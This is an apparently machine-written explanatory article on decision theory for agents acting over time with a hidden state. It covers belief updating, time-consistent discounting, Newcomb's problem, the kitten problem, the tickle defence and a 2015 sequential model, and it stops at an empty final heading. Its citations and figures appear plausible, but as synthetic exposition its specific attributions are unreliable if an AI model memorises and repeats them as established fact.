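# Decision theory for agents that act over time in environments with a hidden state

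## Acting over time with a hidden state, and two ways to count one's own action

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the textbook case, the agent chooses once. It lists its options, assigns a probability and a value to each option's possible outcomes, and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Most agents worth studying choose many times, learn a little after each choice, and never see all of their environment. For example, a doctor may treat a patient for weeks without seeing the infection itself.

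Computer scientists and economists worked out how to plan over many steps under uncertainty. Philosophers have argued, since Robert Nozick published a puzzle about two boxes in 1969, about a single choice in which the agent's own action is evidence about something it cannot see. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) combines these two lines of work, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

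The agent tries to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if the agent takes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing constant when studying raises it. Suppose a pass is worth 100, the effort of studying lowers utility by 10, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.8. Then the expected utility is 70 if he studies and 30 if he doesn't. Nobody disputes this case, because studying both causes a pass and is a sign of one. The dispute is over cases where an action is a sign of an outcome but doesn't cause it.

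### Histories, policies and beliefs

At each step t, an agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which is everything the agent receives at that step, including a payoff u(eₜ). The history, h, is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. The percepts depend on a hidden state, s, a fact about the world that the agent never sees directly. The agent therefore relies on an environment model, μ, which is its probability distribution over hidden states and percepts and, in the 2015 work, over its own actions too. A value function gives the expected sum of future payoffs from following a given policy after a given history.

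The standard computer science model for much of this is the partially observable Markov decision process. Loch and Singh, in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, define it by finite sets of states, actions and observations, an expected reward for each action in each state, and two sets of probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(x | s) is the probability of observing x in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

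A small example shows how an agent tracks a hidden state. A controller runs a pump that is either sound or worn, but it cannot observe which. Each hour of running turns a sound pump into a worn one with probability 0.1, and a worn pump stays worn. After each hour, a gauge reads either high or low. The probability of a high reading is 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.2 if it is sound. Running the pump gives the same payoff in both conditions, so the controller cannot infer the pump's condition from the payoff. At the start, the controller assigns probability 0.2 to the pump being worn.

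The first hour of running changes that belief before any reading comes in, since running causes wear: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Now suppose the gauge reads high. A worn pump accounts for 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 of the probability of that reading, and a sound pump for 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. The new belief is the worn pump's share of the total, 0.224 / 0.368, or about 0.61. A low reading would have brought it down to 0.09. In general, if b(s) is the old belief, the new one is

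b′(s′) ∝ O(x | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The sum carries the old belief through the effect of the action, and the factor in front of it weighs the outcome by the observation. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per step.

After a second hour, the controller's belief that the pump is worn is 0.88 if both readings were high, 0.32 if the gauge read high and then low, 0.47 if it read low and then high, and 0.05 if both were low. The order of the readings matters because the pump can wear out between them, so the later reading is better evidence of its present condition.

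Suppose the controller must now either overhaul the pump at a cost of 6 or leave it alone and lose 10 if it is worn. Overhauling has the lower expected cost when the belief that the pump is worn is above 0.6. The controller should overhaul after two high readings but not after a low reading followed by a high one. A rule that uses only the latest reading has to treat these cases alike. The best rule of that kind overhauls after every high reading, at an expected cost of 3.17, compared with 2.91 for the controller that remembers the earlier reading.

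The controller calculates its belief from the model, which stays the same throughout, and the history of actions and readings. Two controllers with the same model and history must therefore hold the same belief, and a policy that maps whole histories to actions can use all the information available to the agent. The agent can often manage with less than the whole history. Once the controller has calculated the figure 0.88, it can discard the readings, because that figure contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting future readings and losses. Loch and Singh call such a summary a belief state.

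The value of memory depends on the problem. Loch and Singh report from earlier work that, in the worst case, the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily far below the best policy overall. They also tested a grid of eleven squares with a goal in one corner and a penalty square just below it, where the agent senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right. The square beside the penalty looks the same as two other squares. The safe move there is north, so an agent without memory has to go north in all three, and in one of them it bumps into a wall until a random slip frees it. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 memoryless policies, and the best earned 0.024 per step. When the agent also remembers one past observation, there are 1,048,576 policies, and the best earns 0.1124. Memory hardly mattered in another of their grids, where a memoryless policy reached the goal in 416 steps,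 summed over all starting squares, and an agent that saw everything would have needed 404.

The pump calculation treated the controller's decision to run the pump only as a cause of wear, not as evidence about the condition the pump was already in. This assumption is obviously right for a pump.

### Planning backwards

An agent with a belief for every history still has to plan. The standard method is backward induction. The agent first decides what it would do at the last step, for each history that could lead there. It then uses those answers to decide what it would do at the step before, and so on back to the present. For each choice, it needs only the immediate payoffs and the already computed value of what follows.

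In a game with a growing prize, the agent can either take the prize at step t, which gives a reward of t and ends the game, or wait, which gives no reward. An agent with a fixed lifetime m cares about all rewards up to and including step m and none after it. At step m it takes the prize, since a prize at m + 1 is worth nothing to it. At step m − 1 it can have m − 1 now or m at the next step, so it waits. It waits at every earlier step for the same reason. An agent with a lifetime of 10 therefore waits nine times and collects 10, and it never sees a reason to revise the plan. Such a policy is time-consistent, meaning that when the agent reaches each history, the action the policy prescribes is still the best one by the agent's own value function.

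Now suppose the agent's horizon moves forward with each step, so that it always counts only the payoffs at the current step and the next. At step 1 it can take 1 now or 2 at step 2, so it waits, intending to take the 2. At step 2 it also counts the payoff of 3 available at step 3, so it waits again. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing, even though it understands the game perfectly and makes no arithmetic errors.

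The example simplifies one from Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). Their prizes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, never exceeding 1, and their two-step agent also ends with zero. They call this the worst behaviour that time-inconsistent discounting can produce. They add that board-game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw in principle, but that it seldom seems to hurt them, presumably because few strategic games have payoffs like these.

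Their main theorem gives the exact condition for avoiding the trouble. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, when it stands at step k, gives to a payoff at step t. For the two-step agent the weight is 1 when t is k or k + 1 and 0 otherwise. With a fixed lifetime it is 1 for every t up to m, whatever k may be. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive constant α(k) with

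d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights on future payoffs can all scale up or down together as the agent ages, but the ratio between any two of them must stay the same. One direction of the proof is easy, because multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future dates changes as the agent ages. Then some pair of payoffs on those dates has a ratio that lies between the old and new ratios of the weights. An agent choosing between those payoffs will prefer one at first and the other later.

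A 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz follows from this. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay t − k. Moving forward one step must then scale all the weights by a common factor, so each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor γ. This is geometric discounting. In the growing-prize game, a geometric agent with γ = 0.85 does best to take the prize at step 6, where 0.85ᵗ · t peaks at about 2.26, and it keeps to that plan at every earlier step. If the weights can also depend on the date, other schemes are consistent too. For example, with weights of 1/t², the agent looks further ahead as it gets older but never changes its plan.

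People do not discount this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the work, cites the finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a payoff by 1/(1 + κ · delay), reproduces the reversal. With κ = 1 per day, the 100 and 110 dollars are worth 3.23 and 3.44 at the start, and 100 and 55 thirty days later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver who plans throughout life to put money aside for retirement but, each time the moment comes, spends it on one more small indulgence.

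Small departures from consistency cause only small losses. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as the agent at step 1 would measure it, by the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at successive steps. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting a plan off at a large depth, provided the weights have a finite sum and little of that sum lies beyond the cut. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the two-step agent, because that agent shifts a full unit of weight onto a new date at every step. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in an agent that knew its environment, and reproduced a number of the theoretical results.

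Everitt and colleagues avoid this issue by giving their agents a fixed lifetime m, so if an agent still drops its plan, impatience cannot be the reason.

### What to do about a plan one will not keep

An agent may know in advance that it will want something different later. Lattimore and Hutter give a three-step example of what it can do about this. At step 1 the agent can stop and receive 4, or continue and receive 1. If it continues, then at step 2 it can take 3 and get nothing more, or take 1 and receive 3 more at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights the payoffs of the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights the remaining two by 3 and 1.

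At step 1, stopping is worth 2 × 4 = 8, going on and being patient is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, and going on and grabbing is worth 2 + 3 = 5. By step 2 the weights have changed, so grabbing is worth 9 and patience 6. An agent that ignores the coming change goes on at step 1 because it expects to be patient and get 9. At step 2 it grabs instead, which is worth only 5 by its step 1 weights.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do at step 2 and treats that as a fact about the world. Since it will grab, going on is worth only 5, so it stops and gets 8. This is backward induction, with the agent at each step treated as a separate player with its own weights. A resolute agent goes on, keeps to the plan at step 2 because it is the plan, and gets 9.

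Resolute choice does better by the standard of step 1. But at step 2 the resolute agent takes an option that it then values at 6 over one that it values at 9, only because it had planned to. Defenders of sophisticated choice appeal to separability, the principle that the rational choice at a later point depends only on what lies ahead of that point, so the earlier plan is irrelevant. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) presents sophisticated and resolute choice as the two standard ways for an agent to secure consistency, but favors his own policy, "wise choice", which, like resolute choice, gives up separability. Another remedy is precommitment, in which the agent removes the temptation in advance. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who knows that his resolve weakens in the evening and pours the drink away in the morning. A sophisticated agent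 will often accept a loss to be able to precommit.

Sophisticated choice also has a weakness. Suppose the two-step agent in the growing-prize game predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects to take the prize at the next step, it should wait now. If it expects to wait at the next step, it will not get the next prize, so it should take the present one. Exactly two policies are consistent with this reasoning. The agent can take the prize at every odd step, which yields 1, or at every even step, which yields 2. Once the agent expects to follow either policy, it has no reason to deviate. Backward induction cannot choose between them because the game has no last step from which to begin. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 can pick the better policy because it moves first, but they count the ambiguity as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting altogether.

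If the weights are time-consistent, the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents do equally well. But an agent may also abandon a plan because its beliefs have changed. Ordinary learning causes no problem, since a good policy already specifies what to do after every percept that might arrive. Problems can arise when the agent also treats its own actions as evidence.

### Two readings of "if the agent does this"

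Consider one choice only, with a hidden state that was already settled beforehand. The agent takes action a and receives percept e with payoff u(e). Everitt and colleagues describe the situation by a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here one arrow runs from s to e, one from a to e and one from s to a. The last is new: the hidden state may influence what the agent does. The probabilities then split into factors, one for each item in the graph given its causes:

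P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, values an action by conditioning on it, as one would on any other news:

evidential value of a = Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), with P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a).

Causal decision theory values an action as an intervention:

causal value of a = Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), with P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

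The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Computing do(a) means treating the action as if someone had set it from outside. The action's usual causes then no longer influence it, so one cuts every arrow that points into a, deletes the factor P(a | s), and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a falling barometer needle is normally evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushes it down, because the push has replaced air pressure as the cause of the needle's position. Probabilities alone therefore do not determine the causal value, and one also needs a causal graph.

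The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. The evidential agent uses P(s | a), and the causal agent uses P(s). If the action is equally likely in every hidden state, these weights are equal and the two theories agree. This is true of the pump and of most planning problems in computer science, which explains how the field could go so long without choosing between the theories.

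Causal theory came out of an attempt to solve Nozick's puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter, proposed replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to do this, that would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and named the two theories. They distinguished an act's value as news from its effectiveness in bringing about what the agent wants, and argued that only effectiveness should guide choice. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then avoided using such statements, which may have no definite truth value when the outcome is a matter of chance, as with a coin that nobody tosses. Skyrms divided the world into factors that the act cannot influence and factors that it can, and averaged over the first kind using unconditional probabilities. If s stands for the factors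 the act cannot influence and e for the others, his formula is the causal value above.

The case for causal decision theory is that a decision should aim to bring about good outcomes rather than good news about them. If I toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, I have reason to expect heads on the next toss, but the first result doesn't cause the second. Choosing an act because of what it indicates about a settled fact looks like moving a barometer's needle to make it rain. Everitt and colleagues reply on the evidential side that if an action is more likely under some hidden states than others, then learning that one is taking it gives information about the hidden state, whichever way the causal arrows point, and an agent should not ignore information.

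### Newcomb's problem and the parasite

Nozick named the puzzle after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The hidden state is the content of the opaque box.

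Everitt and colleagues start from equal chances that the box is full or empty, and let the predictor err with probability 0.01. Their model therefore gives a probability of 0.99 for one-boxing if the box is full, and 0.99 for two-boxing if it is empty. By Bayes' rule the box is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and with probability 0.01 given that it takes both. The evidential values are

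one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

The causal agent leaves the chance of a full box at one half whatever it does:

one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

both boxes: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000.

The 2015 paper misprints the last figure as 500,500, which is only the second term of the sum. The code Leike and Everitt published with it returns the correct 501,000.

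So the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. For the causal agent, taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever the starting probability that the opaque box is full, because it pays that much more whether the box is full or empty. Philosophers call this dominance. The evidential agent prefers one box as long as the predictor's error rate is below 0.4995, so the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. Situations with this structure are therefore less unusual than the story suggests. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether a candidate is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children are up to, and point out that a predictor of a computer program might be able to read its source code.

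Philosophers remain split. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half chose neither. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, because a one-boxer who gets a million would have had 1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Some of them argue that this holds even if the predictor never errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial compromise, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. A causal theorist who accepts this grants that the best disposition to have and the best act to perform can conflict. The same conflict underlies the dispute between resolute and sophisticated choice, where it arises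 from impatience rather than from a predictor.

Opponents of evidential theory have their own favourite case, which older discussions based on a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer to use a parasite, toxoplasma, because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer and readers of the older version have to ignore that. In their version, the parasite makes its hosts ill and draws them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people.

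Given these figures, an agent that pets the kitten has the parasite with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't has it with probability 0.2. The evidential expected value of petting is therefore 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not petting is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. If the chance of infection is instead held at one half whether or not the agent pets, petting has an expected value of 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and not petting −5. The evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten, even though petting cannot cause infection.

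| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb: take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis: pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Toxoplasmosis: do not pet | −2 | −5 |

Newcomb's problem and the kitten problem have the same form, though many people feel drawn to one-boxing and see no sense in refusing to pet the kitten. In each, one action brings a small sure gain and is bad news about something large that is already settled. The evidential comparison takes the sure gain and subtracts the expected loss that the bad news indicates, while the causal comparison counts only the sure gain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gains 1,000, but the probability of the million is 0.98 lower given that choice, for a net evidential difference of −979,000. Petting the kitten gains 1, but the probability of losing 10 is 0.6 higher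 given that choice, for a net evidential difference of −5.

Everitt and colleagues propose to judge a decision theory by whether its followers win, meaning that they get the most utility. They hold that one-boxing wins in Newcomb's problem and petting wins with the kitten, and conclude that neither theory can be fully correct. The conclusion may well be right, but a single reading of "winning" does not give both verdicts. If it means that people who act this way do better on average, then one-boxers win, but so do people who refuse to pet the kitten, who average −2 against −7 for those who pet it. If it means doing better with the hidden state held fixed, then petting wins, but so does taking both boxes. Justifying both verdicts requires a difference between the cases that neither formula contains. The natural candidate is that the predictor responds to how an agent decides, so an agent that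 decided differently would have faced a different box, whereas the parasite's presence does not depend on how its host decides.

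## A model in which the agent's own actions are uncertain (2015)

In both Newcomb's problem and the kitten problem, the two theories disagree because of P(a | s), the probability of the agent's own action given the hidden state. An agent that acts many times needs such a probability for every action it might take after every history. Everitt, Leike and Hutter proposed an environment model that contains all of these probabilities, so an agent that plans with it is uncertain about its own actions.

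### Outside and inside the environment

Most AI research treats the agent as separate from its environment, with actions and percepts as the only interaction between them. Everitt and colleagues call this dualistic. It fits a chess program, because the position on the board depends on the program's moves and not on how the program chose them. Expected utility is then easy to define. Leonard Savage's decision theory assumes a probability distribution Pₐ over percepts for each action a, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility under Pₐ.

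Everitt and colleagues use the term "physicalistic" for a model in which the agent is part of the environment, and the environment runs the agent's program. The hidden state may then contain information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. A space probe that has to check and repair itself far from Earth needs a model of this kind because it must also predict its own workings. In such a model, an action can be evidence about the hidden state as well as a means to an end. For example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, but it may also be a sign of bad air in the room. Savage's theory can't be applied here until someone specifies Pₐ, the probability distribution over outcomes for action a. Conditioning on the action yields evidential decision theory, while intervening on it yields causal decision theory.

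### The factorisation

Let h be a history of n steps and hᵢ the part of it before step i. The model assigns a probability to each combination of a hidden state and a history:

μ(s, h) = μ(s) · Πᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

The first factor is the prior probability of the hidden state. Each step then adds two factors, the probability of the action given the hidden state and the history, and the probability of the percept given the hidden state, the history and the action.

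Any distribution over these quantities factors in this way. The model adds the assumption that the factors also describe causes. In its causal graph, arrows run from s to every action and percept, and from each action and percept to all later ones. No arrow runs into s or backwards in time.

The hidden state therefore never changes, whereas the pump in the earlier example could wear out. The model can still describe the pump if s is the number of running hours that the pump will survive. The probability that s is 0 (the pump is already worn) is 0.2, and the probability that s is 1 is 0.08, so after one hour the pump is worn with probability 0.28, as before.

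The factorisation also shows how the agent learns from its past actions, because its belief μ(s | h) is proportional to the product on the right of the formula. For the pump, the action probabilities are the same in every hidden state, so they cancel and the agent learns only from the readings. In the kitten problem they differ between states, so the agent's actions are evidence about its health. An agent that has petted one kitten assigns probability 0.8 to being infected. If it pets a second one, and the two choices are independent given its state of health, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Every theory in the 2015 paper, including the causal one, treats past actions as evidence in this way, and the theories differ only in how they treat actions the agent has yet to take.

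### What counts as an optimal policy

With the agent's lifetime fixed at m steps, each of the paper's theories supplies its own value function. Write V^π(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h and following policy π from then on. Everitt and colleagues call π optimal and time-consistent if

π(h) = argmaxₐ V^π(h, a) for every history h of fewer than m steps,

where argmax picks out the action with the highest value.

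This definition changes one action at a time and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. It is the sophisticated agent's test, and backward induction from step m finds a policy that passes. The condition also covers histories that π would never produce, so π cannot pass if it depends on a bad plan for a situation it avoids.

In ordinary planning with a fixed lifetime, a policy that satisfies the definition also has the highest value at the start, although the definition does not require this. This can fail if the agent's plans affect its beliefs about the hidden state, because adopting a plan may give the agent strong evidence that the hidden state is favorable even though the plan recommends an action that the agent will later want to avoid.

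### Why every action needs some probability

Everitt and colleagues require the model to be action-positive, meaning that if a history is possible in a hidden state, every available action has a probability above zero after that history in that state. This is needed because P(e | a) equals P(e and a) divided by P(a), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain not to take a. For an evidential agent that is certain it will not pet the kitten, the value of petting is therefore undefined and can't be compared with the value of refusing. Filling in the missing probability by hand is risky, because an agent that assumes petting would mean certain infection will refuse, and so never get any evidence against the assumption.

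This is why the predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem must have an error rate above zero. For a single choice, the evidential calculation would work even with a perfect predictor, because the agent still takes one box with probability one half overall and can condition on doing so. The values are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. But if the agent first looks into the opaque box and sees the million, taking both boxes has probability zero with a perfect predictor, and the agent cannot work out by conditioning that it would get 1,001,000. The causal agent has a similar problem even without looking. It needs to know what one-boxing pays when the box is empty, but that combination never occurs with a perfect predictor, so the causal graph has to specify the payoff separately.

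Action-positivity guarantees that a value exists, but not that it is sensible. Suppose that infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.0008 and healthy ones with probability 0.0002, a thousandth of the earlier figures. The agent is now 99.95% sure that it will refuse. Petting would still raise its probability of infection to 0.8, so an evidential agent still values petting at −7 and refusing at about −5. Its choice therefore depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities of an action it is almost certain not to take.

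According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degrees of belief about an act while it is deciding whether to perform it. James Joyce replies that an agent may assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. Offering bets may not be a way to measure these probabilities, because a bet on an act can change the chance of the act, as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. Evidential theory needs these probabilities because P(a) is the denominator in its formula, but Joyce points out that causal theory can do without them.

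### How a hidden state can influence a fixed policy

The model seems to contradict itself. A policy π is a fixed function of the history h, so an agent that follows π takes the action π(h) with probability 1 in every hidden state s. Its real action probabilities therefore do not depend on s, and they are not all positive.

Everitt and colleagues answer that μ is the agent's belief while planning, not the distribution that produces the actual history. The agent does not know its future actions while it plans. The environment contains the agent and might modify its algorithm, so the agent may do something it did not plan. They accept that the model and reality will eventually disagree, but they assume that μ represents the environment faithfully in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modelling.

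That removes the contradiction but does not specify where the probabilities μ(a | s, h) come from, and the two standard problems differ on this point. In Newcomb's problem, the 0.99 applies to this particular agent, because the predictor has probably detected whatever the agent is disposed to do. The agent's make-up causes both the prediction and the choice. The arrow from s to a stands in for that common cause, although the money in the box does not itself cause the choice.

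In the kitten problem, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 describe a population. An agent that follows evidential theory relies on these figures when it decides to refuse the kitten, and it refuses whether or not it is infected, unless the parasite also interferes with its reasoning. Once the agent has worked this out, the figures no longer describe agents like itself.

Some philosophers think the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists depends entirely on how an agent should model its own choice. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that both sides can accept the same norm of maximising expected utility conditional on what one does. The two sides differ over whether a decision is an intervention that breaks the link between an act and its usual causes. On Stern's summary of their argument in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent that represents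 itself as intervening will follow causal advice, and one that does not will follow evidential advice. Wolfgang Schwarz objects to tying choice to intervention in this technical sense, because a robot still faces decisions even if prior causes fully determine what it does and leave no room for an intervention.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

In December 2015, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same thing if a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces, because conditioning on an action is then the same as intervening on it. He was commenting on a forum post by IAFF-User-111 (2015), *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed a different model from the one above.

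In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the condition is that μ(a | s, h) equals μ(a | h) for every s. By Bayes' rule,

μ(s | h, a) = μ(s | h) · μ(a | s, h) / μ(a | h).

If the condition holds, the fraction is 1 and the action leaves the belief about s unchanged, so the two theories agree for the same reason as in a single choice.

IAFF-User-111 replied that the model in the post gave a probability for each whole course of events given a policy, and could therefore contain correlations that were not causal. Christiano agreed that the theories differ in such a model. The argument is still correct, and it shows that in the 2015 model, an agent that treats only its next action as evidence can differ from a causal agent only because μ(a | s, h) varies with s. Christiano thought that the usual models in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, were too simple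 to include non-causal correlations. A suitable model might, for instance, correlate the agent's choice of policy with another agent's beliefs.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists have argued that the same condition holds for any agent that knows itself well enough. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) recounts the thought experiment that gives this argument its name, the tickle defense. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. From the tickle, the agent learns everything about the box that it could have learned from its choice, so the choice gives it no further evidence.

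The same reasoning applies to the kitten. Suppose the parasite encourages petting only by producing an urge, which 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel. An agent that notices the urge already assigns probability 0.8 to being infected, and acting on the urge is no further evidence of infection. Petting is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and refusing is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If the agent notices no urge, petting is worth −1 and refusing −2. Petting is worth 1 more in both cases, so an evidential agent that attends to its urges pets the kitten.

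Real causes do not always produce an urge that the agent can notice. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute for the urge, because a common cause can influence its choice only through its beliefs and desires. Khan (2023) gives the derivation in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and c the common cause. Given T, the action is equally probable with or without c. Given T, the action is therefore no evidence about c or about the hidden state s, so P(s | a, T) = P(s | T). In the 2015 model, this amounts to adding a report of the agent's beliefs and desires to the history h, after which μ(a | s, h) no longer varies with s.

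David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the argument works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational, who may be unsure how strong their desires are or may act on something other than beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that causal theory is also hard to follow, because an agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory. Paul Horwich's objection applies even to an agent that knows all its beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such an agent may still not know how they produce its choice, and may doubt that it maximises expected utility at all, so it can still learn something from its choice.

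If the agent knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule, it can predict its action with certainty. Every other action then has probability zero, and evidential theory leaves the value of those actions undefined. The defence therefore needs an agent that knows enough about itself to remove the correlation, but not enough to be certain what it will do. Huttegger handles the extreme cases by taking limits as the probability of an act approaches zero.

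Brian Skyrms asked whether deliberation would ever bring an agent to the required state. In his model, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will take whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. D is the amount by which one-boxing, compared with two-boxing, raises the probability that the box is full. Taking both boxes has the higher value only if D is below 0.001, because the sure gain is a thousandth of the prize. Skyrms assumed that D shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

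An undecided agent starts with a large D and leans towards taking one box. As it grows more confident, D falls. When D reaches 0.001, the two options have equal value and deliberation stops. Suppose D is 0.98 when the agent is evenly split and falls in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking both boxes. The agent then stops at p ≈ 0.00026, almost sure to take one box. In this model, only an agent that begins nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up doing so.

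Huttegger objects that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating while its choice still carries evidence. In his own model, the agent keeps learning about itself even when the options have equal value, so D continues to shrink. Once D is below 0.001, the agent turns towards taking both boxes and becomes certain that it will. Evidential and causal theory then agree in Newcomb's problem, but Huttegger concedes that this result depends on the agent being able to discover everything relevant by introspection. If the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how it decides than it can find out itself, some correlation may remain, and the agent may take one box.

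Khan found that the agreement does not extend easily to a problem in which neither option is better in every state. Death reliably predicts whether a traveller now in Damascus will be there or in Aleppo tomorrow, and waits in the predicted city. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. Suppose introspection has removed the correlation and the traveller assigns probability r to Death being in Damascus. The expected payoff is 10(1 − r) for staying and 10r − 1 for fleeing, so staying is better only if r is below 0.55. The value of r depends on the details of the deliberation, which do not matter in Newcomb's problem because, without the correlation, taking both boxes is better at every probability.

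### Where the correlation comes from

The tickle defence is most convincing for medical cases, where a condition affects behaviour through urges or tastes the agent can notice. It is weaker in cases with a good predictor. Everitt and colleagues mention spouses who predict whether their partners will be faithful. Such a prediction may draw on habits the partner has never noticed. A predictor who can read a program's source code may know far more about the program than the program can learn by monitoring itself.

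Copies and agents of similar design are another source. Everitt and colleagues write that an agent among others like it meets "echoes" of its own decision making. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If two programs of similar design make the same choice 90% of the time, whichever option one takes, cooperating has an evidential value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Causal theory recommends defecting, because it pays 2 more if the other program cooperates and 1 more if it defects. The 2015 model can represent this case if s describes the shared design and the percept includes the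 other program's move, although a causal graph has no arrow for the purely logical link between two exact copies.

Introspection helps less here than with the parasite. A program that detects its own inclination to cooperate can infer that its copy probably has the same inclination, and may then lean toward defecting. But if the copy runs the same code on the same inputs, it will detect the same inclination and also lean toward defecting. The correlation therefore extends to the program's second thoughts, and a predictor that simulates the program to the end will reproduce them too.

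## Treating the next action or the whole policy as evidence (2015)

An evidential agent that acts more than once must decide which of its actions to treat as evidence about the hidden state. Its next action may be evidence, but so may its later actions, which its policy already specifies. Everitt and colleagues defined a theory for each option. In sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent counts only its next action as evidence, while in sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it counts its whole future policy. They describe the first as updating on "what I do next" and the second as updating on "the kind of agent I am".

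### The two value functions

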